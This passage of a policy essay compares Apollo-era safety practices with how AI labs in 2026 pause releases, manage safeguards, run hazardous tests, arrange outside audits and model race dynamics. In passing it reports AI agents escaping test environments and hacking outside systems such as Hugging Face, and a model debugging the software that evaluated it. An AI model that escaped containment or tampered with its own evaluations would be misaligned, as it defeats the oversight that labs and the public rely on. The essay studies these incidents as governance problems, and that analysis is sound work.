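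In September, OpenAI held back a finished model after a bad result. Anthropic instead postponed a model that didn't exist yet because its safeguards weren't ready. The Apollo equivalent would be stopping before the factory started work rather than at the flight readiness review. Stopping that early avoids the trouble NASA had with the late design reviews of spacecraft 012.

Anthropic also announced that it was pausing the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It had moved dozens of technical staff from building models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. It would also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research aimed at making future models more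 capable.

The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build more capable successors. Amodei proposed that lawmakers require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as Anthropic's trial.

Amodei argued that the six-week delay was a real sacrifice. He called it "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. This is a fair point about Anthropic's commercial position, since a lab with a three-month lead would give up nearly half of it by waiting six weeks.

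Anthropic first sold shares to the public on November 19, and their price rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The rise may mean that the stock market puts less pressure on schedules than people assume. It may also reflect rumors, spread over the weekend, that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption, which could have persuaded some buyers that the company was further ahead than they had thought. One day's trading isn't enough to separate these explanations.

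One reader on the forum LessWrong doubted that the delay was real. Responding to StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, the reader asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and be using its chips for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Other readers answered that moving so many researchers was costly and that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. These answers are reasonable, but they rely on trusting the company and its staff, because nobody outside Anthropic could see the schedule that the delay was said to have changed.

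### How much time the delay buys

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown, modeled the effect of the six-week delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the group's model the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The group thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

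The figure is so small because Anthropic delayed one training run but did not stop its research. Its staff can keep improving their methods with existing models, and the run that starts in January will probably benefit from what they learn.

In the same model, the 14-day wait has a larger effect if Anthropic keeps applying it to every new AI model while AI is taking over AI research. It then delays the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A 60-to-90-day wait delays the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

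A short wait can cause a longer delay because it applies to each new model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people, by 37 days, and that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models separate today's AI from superintelligence. Six full waits of 14 days would then add up to 84 days. The modeled delay is less than half of that because researchers keep using the previous model during each wait, and it is only slightly worse.

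Gould and Bostock's result is not independent confirmation of the AI Futures Project's, since both come from the same model. Lifland is highly uncertain about the medians for the longer waiting period. The ranking of the two measures is easier to trust than the number of days, because one measure applies once and the other repeatedly.

Critics used the estimates to argue that Anthropic had given up very little. Häggström compared the company to a driver in thick fog near a cliff who slows from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Anthropic was still racing toward superintelligence in order to influence how others raced, and that the standard it hoped to spread was inadequate.

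Their criticism is strong if the delay was meant to postpone dangerous AI, but Amodei said its main purpose was to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment before training began. For that purpose, the value of the six weeks depends on what the company gets done in them, which a forecast of dates can't show. The forecast does show that the delay can be expensive for Anthropic and still make almost no difference to when the danger arrives, so Amodei's description of the sacrifice and the critics' description of its effect can both be true.

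### Who can stop a release

| Date in 2026 | What the lab stopped | What went on | What it disclosed about its reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| August, OpenAI | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release; its largest planned run for longer | Smaller training runs, evaluations, products | A possible Critical rating for Astra, and the hack, but no full account of it |
| September, OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of its existing models | Two areas in which the model did worse than its predecessor |
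| November, Anthropic | Pretraining of the next model for at least six weeks; general release of new frontier models | Research with existing models | Alignment and security not yet at the standard it wanted |

In all three cases the company itself decided to stop. The safety staff clearly had influence, since OpenAI's leaders acted on bad test results at an awkward moment. But that influence depends on who is in charge and how much a delay would hurt the company that month. OpenAI's written rules let leadership reject its advisers' recommendations, and Anthropic's leaders had already withdrawn one commitment to pause.

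The US government showed in June that it could take models off the market. That power would have been little help against the models that hacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not put them on sale.

Lab employees can complain, sign statements, talk to reporters or leave. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety, spoke at a protest outside its San Francisco headquarters on the day the company went public. An engineer who objected to Apollo 8 could do so in a meeting chaired by Low or Phillips, where the answer was recorded. The labs may hold similar meetings, but outsiders rarely see the records.

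The known cases can't show how often schedule pressure overrides safety concerns. A lab gains some credit for announcing that it held a model back, but it has little reason to announce that it released one after its testers argued over it. Such releases would become public only through a leak, an accident or a court case. Three stops in four months might mean that the labs had become more careful, or that their models had become dangerous enough that even a careless lab would have stopped.

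Outside researchers can learn more when a lab gives them access. Weeks before Amodei's announcement, the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff at the company's invitation. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to help from AI.

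## Which Apollo practices AI labs could adopt

*What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, a 2026 essay also titled *Moonshot Safety*, argues that NASA reached the Moon because of its safety rules. It says a lab that copied those rules would earn enough trust to deploy systems that nobody would accept from its rivals. Its main evidence is that Apollo skipped no step on the way to the landing and that NASA halted the program for twenty months after the Apollo 1 fire.

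The record contradicts the first claim. NASA cancelled the second uncrewed test of the lunar module, put a crew on the third Saturn V instead of flying another uncrewed test, and dropped a planned mission. It sent Apollo 8 to the Moon early because the lunar module was late. The second claim is true only of crewed flights. No American flew in space for more than 20 months, but NASA launched three uncrewed Apollo flights in that time, and the builders of the lunar module used the delay to catch up. The essay also contrasts NASA with a Soviet program that never paused, although Komarov's death three months after the fire made the Soviets reassess their plans too.

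Apollo is therefore weak evidence that the most careful competitor wins. It may be a more useful model for AI labs than the essay suggests, because labs in a hurry will skip steps, as NASA did. NASA usually decided in a formal review which steps to skip, and usually kept a fallback.

### Freezing the model, its safeguards and its tests

Under NASA's configuration management, nobody could change an approved design until a board had weighed the effects, and Low assumed that any change voided the earlier tests. An AI lab has to keep track of more than the model's weights, because its users reach a system that also includes the company's standing instructions, the tools the model may use, filters that block dangerous requests, and monitoring that flags suspicious accounts. A safety test measures that whole system as it stood on the day of the test, with a particular set of questions and particular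 grading software.

In a hypothetical case, a lab's testers spend 20 working days making 2,000 attempts to get a model to help with a biological weapon, and a filter stops all of them. By the formula used for the Saturn V, this rules out a success rate above about 0.15 percent with 95 percent confidence. Shortly before the release, biologists with early access complain that the filter also blocks ordinary questions about vaccines, and an engineer loosens it in an afternoon. Nobody has changed the model, but the testers made their 2,000 attempts against a filter that the lab no longer uses.

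The testers have two days left, enough for 200 attempts. If the new filter stops all 200, the lab can rule out only success rates above about 1.5 percent. Suppose people make 10,000 serious attempts a month after the release. Before the change, the lab could be fairly confident that no more than about 15 of them would succeed, but after it, the limit is about 150. Both numbers are optimistic, because real attackers learn from their failures and try methods that the testers didn't think of.

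Loosening a filter could also affect people who never hear about the change. If the monitoring team suspends any account after five blocked requests, a looser filter will block fewer requests and leave more suspicious accounts open. Under NASA's interface control documents, the engineer would have had to warn that team. A change board could then have kept the old filter, postponed the release, or given the looser filter only to biologists whose identity the lab had checked.

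The July 8 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a goal of "eyes on everything" inside the company. Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for problems. Such logs would have helped the Air Force with its Atlas missiles, which often didn't match their drawings. But they record changes already made, unlike a change board, which decides beforehand whether to allow them. The policy also suggests that a developer might write one safety analysis for a broad category of models instead of one per release. That would save work, but a lab could then ship a loosened filter under an analysis written for the old filter.

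*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule closer to NASA's. Every audit finding would state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them stopped being true. Without such a rule, a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep adjusting their models and the software around them. New releases and serious incidents would trigger fresh reviews, and automated monitoring would track the parts that change fastest.

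The tests also need protection from careless changes. According to *Moonshot Safety*, Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 that its staff, short of time, had used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was evaluating it. Anthropic called this a potential risk that it was monitoring. The essay says that nobody independently checked the affected software. The bugs may have been trivial, and Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this, but test results are harder to trust when a model can edit the software that evaluates it. *Moonshot Safety* recommends allowing this only with a written justification and a check by a separate team using a different model or no AI.

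Labs could adopt configuration management more easily than NASA did in one respect, because software copies are identical. A lab can record exactly what it tested and rerun automated tests overnight. But a model has no drawings to show which behavior a change in its weights will affect, so after any further training the lab has to assume, as Low did, that none of the earlier results hold. The practical order is to freeze the weights, then the safeguards, and then start the slow tests done by people.

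### Who decides that a model is ready

At a formal readiness review before each Apollo flight, officials went through a list of conditions and either signed for them or wrote down the exceptions. Safety frameworks are the labs' nearest equivalent. In its framework, OpenAI bases the conditions for release on whether a model could contribute to severe harm, which it defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

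*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the 2025 version, objects that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it does not say how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. The analysis also points out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to a model at the Critical level. Sixteen months later, OpenAI had to work this out within weeks because Astra might have reached that level. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework by August 18.

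NASA had no good way to be certain that a system was reliable either, and it gave up on proving reliability by tests alone. Its advantage was that a named engineer signed for each subsystem and listed its remaining problems.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The six reviews that Mueller and Phillips laid down have no counterpart to this clause. OpenAI promises that it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and that it would keep its safeguards "at a level more protective." Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when the framework came out.

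The promise to announce any adjustment is the most useful of these conditions because outsiders can check it. The test of overall risk is weaker than it looks because it gets easier to meet the worse a rival behaves. Once a rival has released an unprotected model, anyone who wants to misuse AI already has one, so loosening OpenAI's safeguards adds less danger. If every lab had such a clause, the others would only have to be more careful than the least careful lab.

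Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

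Anthropic argues in the policy that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It promises to follow the stricter recommendations only when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

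The argument is serious, but the policy says this situation "has not yet arisen." In November Anthropic postponed its next training run by at least six weeks without waiting for anyone else. That delay is consistent with the policy, which says only that the company can't commit unconditionally. But it suggests that Anthropic could promise in advance to pause for a limited time, even if an open-ended promise would be reckless.

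In the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, readers disagreed about whether Anthropic's earlier promise had ever been unconditional. One quoted an older explanation of such commitments, which said that a developer would delay "if needed" and also discussed escape clauses. OpenAI's clause is at least more explicit than Anthropic's old promise, which people could interpret in different ways.

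Anthropic's current recommendations call for a "strong argument" that a model is safe, rather than fixed safety levels. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that developers may differ widely on what counts as a strong argument. *Moonshot Safety* proposed forcing the company to define its next safety level within six months, but by July the recommendations no longer depended on those levels.

One of the remaining thresholds leaves Anthropic a lot of room for judgment. It applies when AI progress reaches twice its earlier rate, plausibly because AI is doing the research, and Anthropic decides for itself whether that has happened. Model Evaluation and Threat Research estimated that Anthropic was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, which sounds close to the threshold. But the estimate covered only well-specified tasks, and the policy compares progress with a period when AI contributed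 little to the research, not with the previous year.

To adopt NASA's version, a lab would have to publish which test results would stop a release before it had the results. One named executive would sign the decision, as Paine did for Apollo 8, and the lab would publish each exception with the reason for it. These practices wouldn't require the lab to slow down, but they would make it embarrassing to go ahead with a release after a failed test.

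### Treating tests as dangerous

After the Apollo 1 fire, NASA classed every test in pure oxygen as hazardous and required trained support crews and rescue equipment at the pad. AI labs could treat their own tests as hazardous too. Tests can be riskier than products, because testers often switch off a model's refusals and give it powerful tools to find out the most it can do. In 2026, AI agents at several labs got out of their test environments and into other organizations' systems.

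The Chernobyl nuclear accident also happened during a safety test. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers can learn from past disasters, recounts that the test began many hours late, at night, because nearby factories needed the plant's power to meet their production quotas. The late shift did not recognize that the reactor was in a dangerous state.

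OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, treats research, internal use and public release as separate stages, each with its own safeguards. OpenAI keeps models in contained environments during research, and it tests their alignment and monitors them closely when its staff use them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors all internal uses that involve tools. The company also accepted that isolated environments alone could not contain its most capable models. This closes much of the gap that OpenAI had admitted to in August.

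Monitoring starts only when a test does, whereas NASA's hazard classification required people to prepare for an emergency before they could begin. A lab could do the same by listing the conditions that make a run hazardous, such as a connection to an outside network, disabled refusals or a high score on hacking tests. NASA's list failed in January 1967 because it covered fuel and explosives but not what was inside the cabin. A lab's list would therefore need a general rule to cover hazards its writers had not imagined, for example that any test in conditions nobody has tried before counts as hazardous.

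A hazardous test would then need someone on duty with the power to stop it, a shutdown that the staff had practiced, and a way to reach the owners of any outside system the model got into. *Moonshot Safety* also proposes tests in which a model tries to defeat its evaluation, with a planned response to each kind of failure. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can largely automate research, internal controls bind everyone, including a company's chief executive. Most of these measures would cost little money. Their main drawback is that researchers could no longer start certain experiments whenever they liked.

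### Letting outsiders check

NASA's flight safety offices and the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel could review Apollo but not stop it. In September 2026 the AI industry accepted a similar arrangement. On September 29 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence together with executives of six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI), according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

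1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the teams and auditors and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

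The board committee improves on Apollo's outside panel, which reported to the Administrator, who also had to meet the deadline. But the layers deal with finding and fixing problems, and none of them gives a named person the power to halt a training run. The accord also creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled.

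Some labs have gone further with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a lab with access like an employee's. Amodei proposed them for the whole industry in September, and by November Anthropic had begun working with some. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four groups that will assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring: Apollo Research, Goodfire, Model Evaluation and Threat Research, and Transluce. The company's protocols cover secure on-site workspace, conversations with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest, and when the assessors may publish.

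Webb's "scouts", the consultants he sent around NASA, were an earlier version of embedded evaluators, but they did not ensure that he heard about Phillips's findings at North American. Evaluators who can publish what they find have an advantage over the scouts because they don't depend on one executive's willingness to listen. Their freedom to publish fully and promptly therefore matters as much as their access to information.

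Brundage and colleagues proposed the most detailed plan for outside checks. Auditors would examine whole companies, including the models a company uses only internally, and each audit would provide one of four levels of confidence. The lowest level matches the best current practice. At the second, which the paper recommends the leading labs adopt soon, auditors would see more private information and rely less on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the methods for the top two levels don't exist yet.

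The paper also proposes rules to keep auditors honest. Companies and auditors would have to disclose their financial ties, and people would have to wait before moving between them. Standard terms would stop a lab from shopping for a friendly auditor, and a separate body would oversee the auditors. Staff from three of the four groups that OpenAI chose helped write the paper, and those groups stand to gain from more auditing. But these staff are also among the few people who have done this work, and the proposals on payment and waiting periods would restrict their own organizations.

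The European Union's AI Act requires developers to evaluate their models but does not define what a sufficient evaluation is, according to *Moonshot Safety*. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices match the California law and the code of practice that accompanies the AI Act. Neither law requires anything like an outside inspector with the power to stop a launch.

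In August the White House reviewed a voluntary framework that lets companies submit advanced models for government tests up to 30 days before release, according to Goryachev (2026), in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*. The rules are not public, so labs without access to them can't plan for them. Smaller labs have complained about this, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*.

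Several proposals would legally require testing that is now voluntary. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that only the federal government has the classified intelligence and weapons expertise that some tests need. According to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), it came out in June alongside a bipartisan draft bill, in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. Amodei wants legislation to require audits and embedded evaluators. IFP, a think tank in Washington, proposes giving the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year, because inspectors need staff and computers.

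Whoever checks a model needs time. Outside evaluators usually get days with a new model, according to *Moonshot Safety*, while the European code recommends at least 20 business days. *Moonshot Safety* proposes a legal minimum of 60. At 100 attempts a day, as in the filter example, five days without a success would rule out a success rate above 0.6 percent, 20 days a rate above 0.15 percent, and 60 days a rate above 0.05 percent. The extra weeks probably help more by letting evaluators learn how the model behaves and invent attacks they would not have thought of on the first day.

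### Inquiries after an accident

After the Apollo 1 fire, a board separate from the program office investigated, and NASA published its findings in about ten weeks. AI labs investigate their own incidents and decide what to tell the public. OpenAI has taken steps toward a routine for this, though it still writes the reports itself. Its September guidelines for safety cases include a part on investigating incidents in which a model misbehaves, and its November post has a section on incident response and disclosure.

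The Apollo board criticized the spacecraft more harshly than it criticized the managers, and a lab's internal inquiry is likely to have the same weakness. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on September 29, 2026, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Engineers studying how a model escaped would have no reason to look for a warning that an executive had ignored. The public learned of the OpenAI warnings from a newspaper, much as Congress obtained the Phillips notes from an unofficial source in 1967.

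To adopt NASA's practice properly, a lab would need to write down in advance who investigates and what evidence staff must preserve. The investigators should not report to the people who run the training, and their instructions should cover management from the start. A deadline for publishing the report would also help. Publishing full technical detail could teach others how to repeat an attack, which NASA did not have to worry about. For audits, Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the complete report to directors and sometimes regulators, and a redacted one to the public. The same compromise would suit inquiries.

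A lab can't create its own equivalent of the Senate committee. IFP wants Congress to require incident reporting and protect whistleblowers. California requires labs to report incidents to the state, so officials learn that something happened, but the requirement doesn't produce a public account of why. Amodei also mentions a hotline that the White House is setting up with China for reporting incidents. It could keep either government from misreading an accident in the other's country, but it isn't a way to investigate one.

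*What will be AI's Challenger disaster* (2025) uses the shuttle program to argue that it took a disaster to reset NASA's approach. NASA's record is discouraging, because it lost crews in 1967, 1986 and 2003, and each later inquiry found some of the same faults as the one before. Inquiries seem to fix hardware more reliably than organizations. Labs have already had incidents in which nobody died, and they could learn as much from those if they investigated them as seriously as NASA investigated the 1967 fire.

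### Time in reserve

Apollo 11 landed 164 days before its end-of-decade deadline. An AI lab has no such final deadline, so its schedule reserve would have to be a fixed interval, such as a minimum number of days between freezing a system and releasing it.

Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for research on more capable ones is a reserve in this sense, but its six-week delay was not, because the company chose it only after finding that its safeguards were not ready. A fixed interval is easier to defend because nobody has to argue for it in the week when a delay is most damaging.

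*Moonshot Safety* proposes an evaluation period of 60 business days, or 12 weeks. If it had started on August 7, when OpenAI announced that Astra might be at the Critical level, the evaluation would have run until the end of October. OpenAI released the model about seven weeks before then and had planned to release its successor in October. A lab that kept releasing at that pace would have to start training each new model before it had finished testing the last one. The Air Force overlapped its work on Atlas in the same way and ended up adding controls.

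More computing power could shorten automated testing, but it can't make people think faster. A reserve of 20 business days may therefore be a more realistic starting point for most releases, with the longer period for models near a lab's most serious thresholds.

Keeping the reserve is harder. Kroll and colleagues write that organizations often make up for delays by cutting into their safety margins. They cite the US Navy submarine Scorpion, which was later lost. Because of Cold War demands, the Navy had cut safety-critical work from its overhaul and sent it back to sea. NASA's managers similarly used up the margin before the Node 2 launch without moving the date.

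A schedule reserve is safer if the person who controls it isn't responsible for the release date. The lab could also publish how much of the reserve each model used, as Seamans's trend charts showed slipping dates to everyone at NASA. *Moonshot Safety* recommends a legal minimum testing period, because a lab that tests thoroughly on its own loses time to its rivals.

### Rules without the habits behind them

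Kroll and colleagues doubt that organizations can import safety practices one at a time. They see culture as a set of norms that determine which actions people regard as legitimate, and they warn that engineers tend to treat it as something to install, like an operating system. A junior engineer may be free to object, but the objection changes nothing unless the organization has agreed beforehand to accept a short-term loss in response.

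Appointing an official critic may not help much. Experiments on teams have found that a person assigned to play devil's advocate has little effect if the others know that the role is a formality. Mueller asked for criticism before Apollo 8, but he still decided what to do with it.

The shuttle program strongly supports their view, since it kept Apollo's reviews and still flew with known faults. But rules can sometimes work without a new culture. Once NASA classed oxygen tests as hazardous, rescue crews stood by whether or not anyone's attitude had changed. In a lab with poor habits, a practice seems most likely to survive if it takes effect automatically, such as a rule that test results expire when the filter changes, and least likely if it depends on a manager's willingness to hear bad news.

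By that standard, OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing a training run is more promising than most of the company's written framework, because it settles what to do before an alert comes, as Kroll and colleagues advise. They would probably still object to the labs' frameworks as a whole, because they argue that safety depends on how people and institutions use AI and reject talk of risk from AI itself. Their paper is therefore less helpful on models that break out of a test, where part of the danger comes from what the model does.

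Labs could begin most of the six practices alone, but some need help from outside.

| Practice | NASA's version | What labs do now | What is missing | Could one lab start alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration management | Boards weighed each change, which voided earlier tests | Anthropic plans logs of all critical development work | A rule for which results lapse after a late change | Yes |
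| Readiness reviews | Listed conditions, signed exceptions, a named decider | Safety frameworks with thresholds and exceptions for rivals | Stopping conditions published before the tests, and one signature | Yes, though rivals may not follow |
| Hazardous tests | All tests in pure oxygen counted as hazardous after the fire | OpenAI monitors internal uses that involve tools | Classification and emergency plans before a test starts | Yes |
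| Outside review | Safety offices and a panel that could only advise | The accord's four layers; embedded evaluators | Power to stop work, enough time, and independent payment | Partly |
| Accident inquiries | A separate board and a published report | Companies investigate themselves | Investigators outside the program, with management in their remit | Partly |
| Reserved time | 164 days left at the landing | Anthropic's 14-day wait before research use | A fixed period between freezing and releasing a system | Yes, at a cost to its lead |

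## Where the comparison with Apollo breaks down

NASA was competing with the Soviet Union, but no other American organization could fly crews when NASA stopped doing so after the Apollo 1 fire. When a frontier AI lab stops work, its rivals carry on.

### Several teams and one prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, with nobody controlling the pace. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

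A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, while at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − D. Overtaking is therefore worth just under s − D to the follower, because that is its chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, which is the leader's chance of success multiplied by the value the follower puts on it. The follower gains by overtaking if

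s − D > (1 − e)s,

which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses s = D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70 percent. With an enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.6, and the risk is 40 percent. Both teams want to avoid a disaster, but in the first case the leader accepts a 70 percent chance of one because it would lose to a less careful follower if it took more care.

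Armstrong and colleagues did not include regulation, but a legal minimum for safety, m, is easy to add to their model. If m + D is higher than D/e, the leader can raise its safety to m + D without losing, because the follower can't go below m to overtake it.

| Legal minimum, with a lead of 0.3 | Disaster risk at enmity 1 | Disaster risk at enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40% |
| 0.2 for both teams | 50% | 40% |
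| 0.5 for both teams | 20% | 20% |
| 0.5 for the leader only | just over 80% | 40% |

Requiring both teams to meet a minimum safety level of 0.5 keeps the risk below the 50 percent that the minimum permits, because the leader can spend its whole lead on extra precautions. A weak minimum helps only when enmity is high. A minimum that binds only the leader can make things worse. At an enmity of 1, the follower overtakes a leader held at 0.5 by choosing a safety level just under 0.2. This matches the familiar objection that regulating American labs would let a foreign one win. In the model, the objection holds only if the follower hates to lose and is close behind, since a lead of 0.5 would remove the danger.

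The Moon race fits the model too, except in its stakes. It had two teams, and Kennedy cared far more about beating the Soviets than about space. NASA also cut test flights, as the model would predict, although NASA's own deadline explains most of the cuts. But a Soviet crash would have hurt the Soviets and helped NASA, whereas in the model a disaster ruins both teams.

### Newer models of the race

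In Armstrong's model, a lab that adds safety automatically loses speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) treats safety and speed separately. In its model, each lab divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research into stronger models. Three labs race from the point where AI automates machine learning engineering to the point where it outperforms human scientists in every field. Gan takes the starting assumptions from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, in which the race takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe.

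In Gan's model, if one rule set the speed of all three labs to maximize their joint profits, the period would last 69 months and the risk would fall to 6 percent. If a rule instead raised the share of each lab's computing power used for safety research from 5 to 25 percent, the labs would put all the rest into going faster, and the risk would fall only to about 54 percent. The percentages depend on the model's assumptions, but the comparison suggests that a law on safety work also needs a limit on speed. The White House accord that six companies signed in September has no such limit, and in the model it does not slow the race.

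Adding competitors makes matters worse in most of these models. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that as the number of firms grows, the industry shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect a loss on average. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm that had dropped out just as hard, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

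These models differ on whether one careful lab can slow the others. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors think it can, if its commitment is convincing. In Gan's model, one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, and whether rivals slow down at all depends on the size of the prize relative to the rest of the labs' value. With Gan's standard numbers, a small slowdown by one lab has no effect on the others. Gan also finds that a voluntary pledge by all the labs to go slowly would not hold, because each would gain by speeding up again.

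Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful about voluntary restraint. In their model two firms can change speed at any moment, while safety research advances at a fixed fraction, g, of a racing firm's top speed. A disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is, which they measure as a rate of disaster:

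- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a joint slowdown.
- Between that and (1 − g)α, racing and keeping pace with safety are both stable, and each firm does what it expects the other to do.
- Above (1 − g)α, constant racing is no longer stable, because the leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does.

With g at one half, α at 2 and β at 1, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. The range between them matters most for the labs, because there a firm that sees its rival cheat can punish it by racing. If firms hide their newest models, a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before anyone responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

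Armstrong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about secrecy. If capabilities range from 0 to 1 and enmity is 1, two teams face an average disaster risk of 67 percent when they know each other's capabilities and 50 percent when they know nobody's, not even their own. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, so they can use information only to work out how much safety they must give up to win. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they learn. Real labs make these choices again with every model, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is the better guide, and it supports letting outsiders see models that a lab uses only internally.

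A government could pass a law that sets one pace for every lab in the country. The labs would then be in much the same position as NASA, which had no domestic competitor but still had a foreign rival.

### No finish line

Everyone could see whether NASA had landed on the Moon. Its managers could judge every proposal by whether it was needed for the landing, and they turned down changes and experiments that were not. An AI lab has no similar test, since nearly any improvement is useful to some customer.

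*Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) proposes that the United States run an Apollo-style program for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The paper praises Apollo for being public, civilian and broad. But it also describes AGI as a general-purpose technology, valuable in countless fields, and the program's seven aims range from teaching people to use AI to building power stations. No single event could show that such a program had succeeded, the way the Moon landing did for Apollo.

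Apollo's deadline stopped mattering once NASA landed on the Moon on July 20, 1969, but AI labs have no finish line, so the pressure on them doesn't let up. A lab that has released one model is already training the next, and a shortcut that its staff took once in an emergency can become the normal way of working. The space shuttle is a closer match in this respect, because NASA flew it year after year without a final goal and got used to its faults.

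AI labs' lack of a national deadline ought to make caution easier. A lab that releases a model in March instead of January breaks no promise to the nation. A readiness review also requires only a list of conditions for the next release, not a national goal, and a lab can write that list without knowing where its research will end.

### Who takes the risk

Astronauts volunteered for Apollo and had some say in how dangerous it was. They got most of the changes they wanted in the early command module and had a seat on Low's change board. Their consent was imperfect, because nobody had told the crew of Apollo 1 that the ground test was hazardous. Technicians also got hurt when a rocket stage exploded on its stand. But people far from the program faced little risk from it.

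Anthropic, by contrast, warned in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu. Investors who read this can decline to buy the shares, but they and everyone else would still be exposed to the risks.

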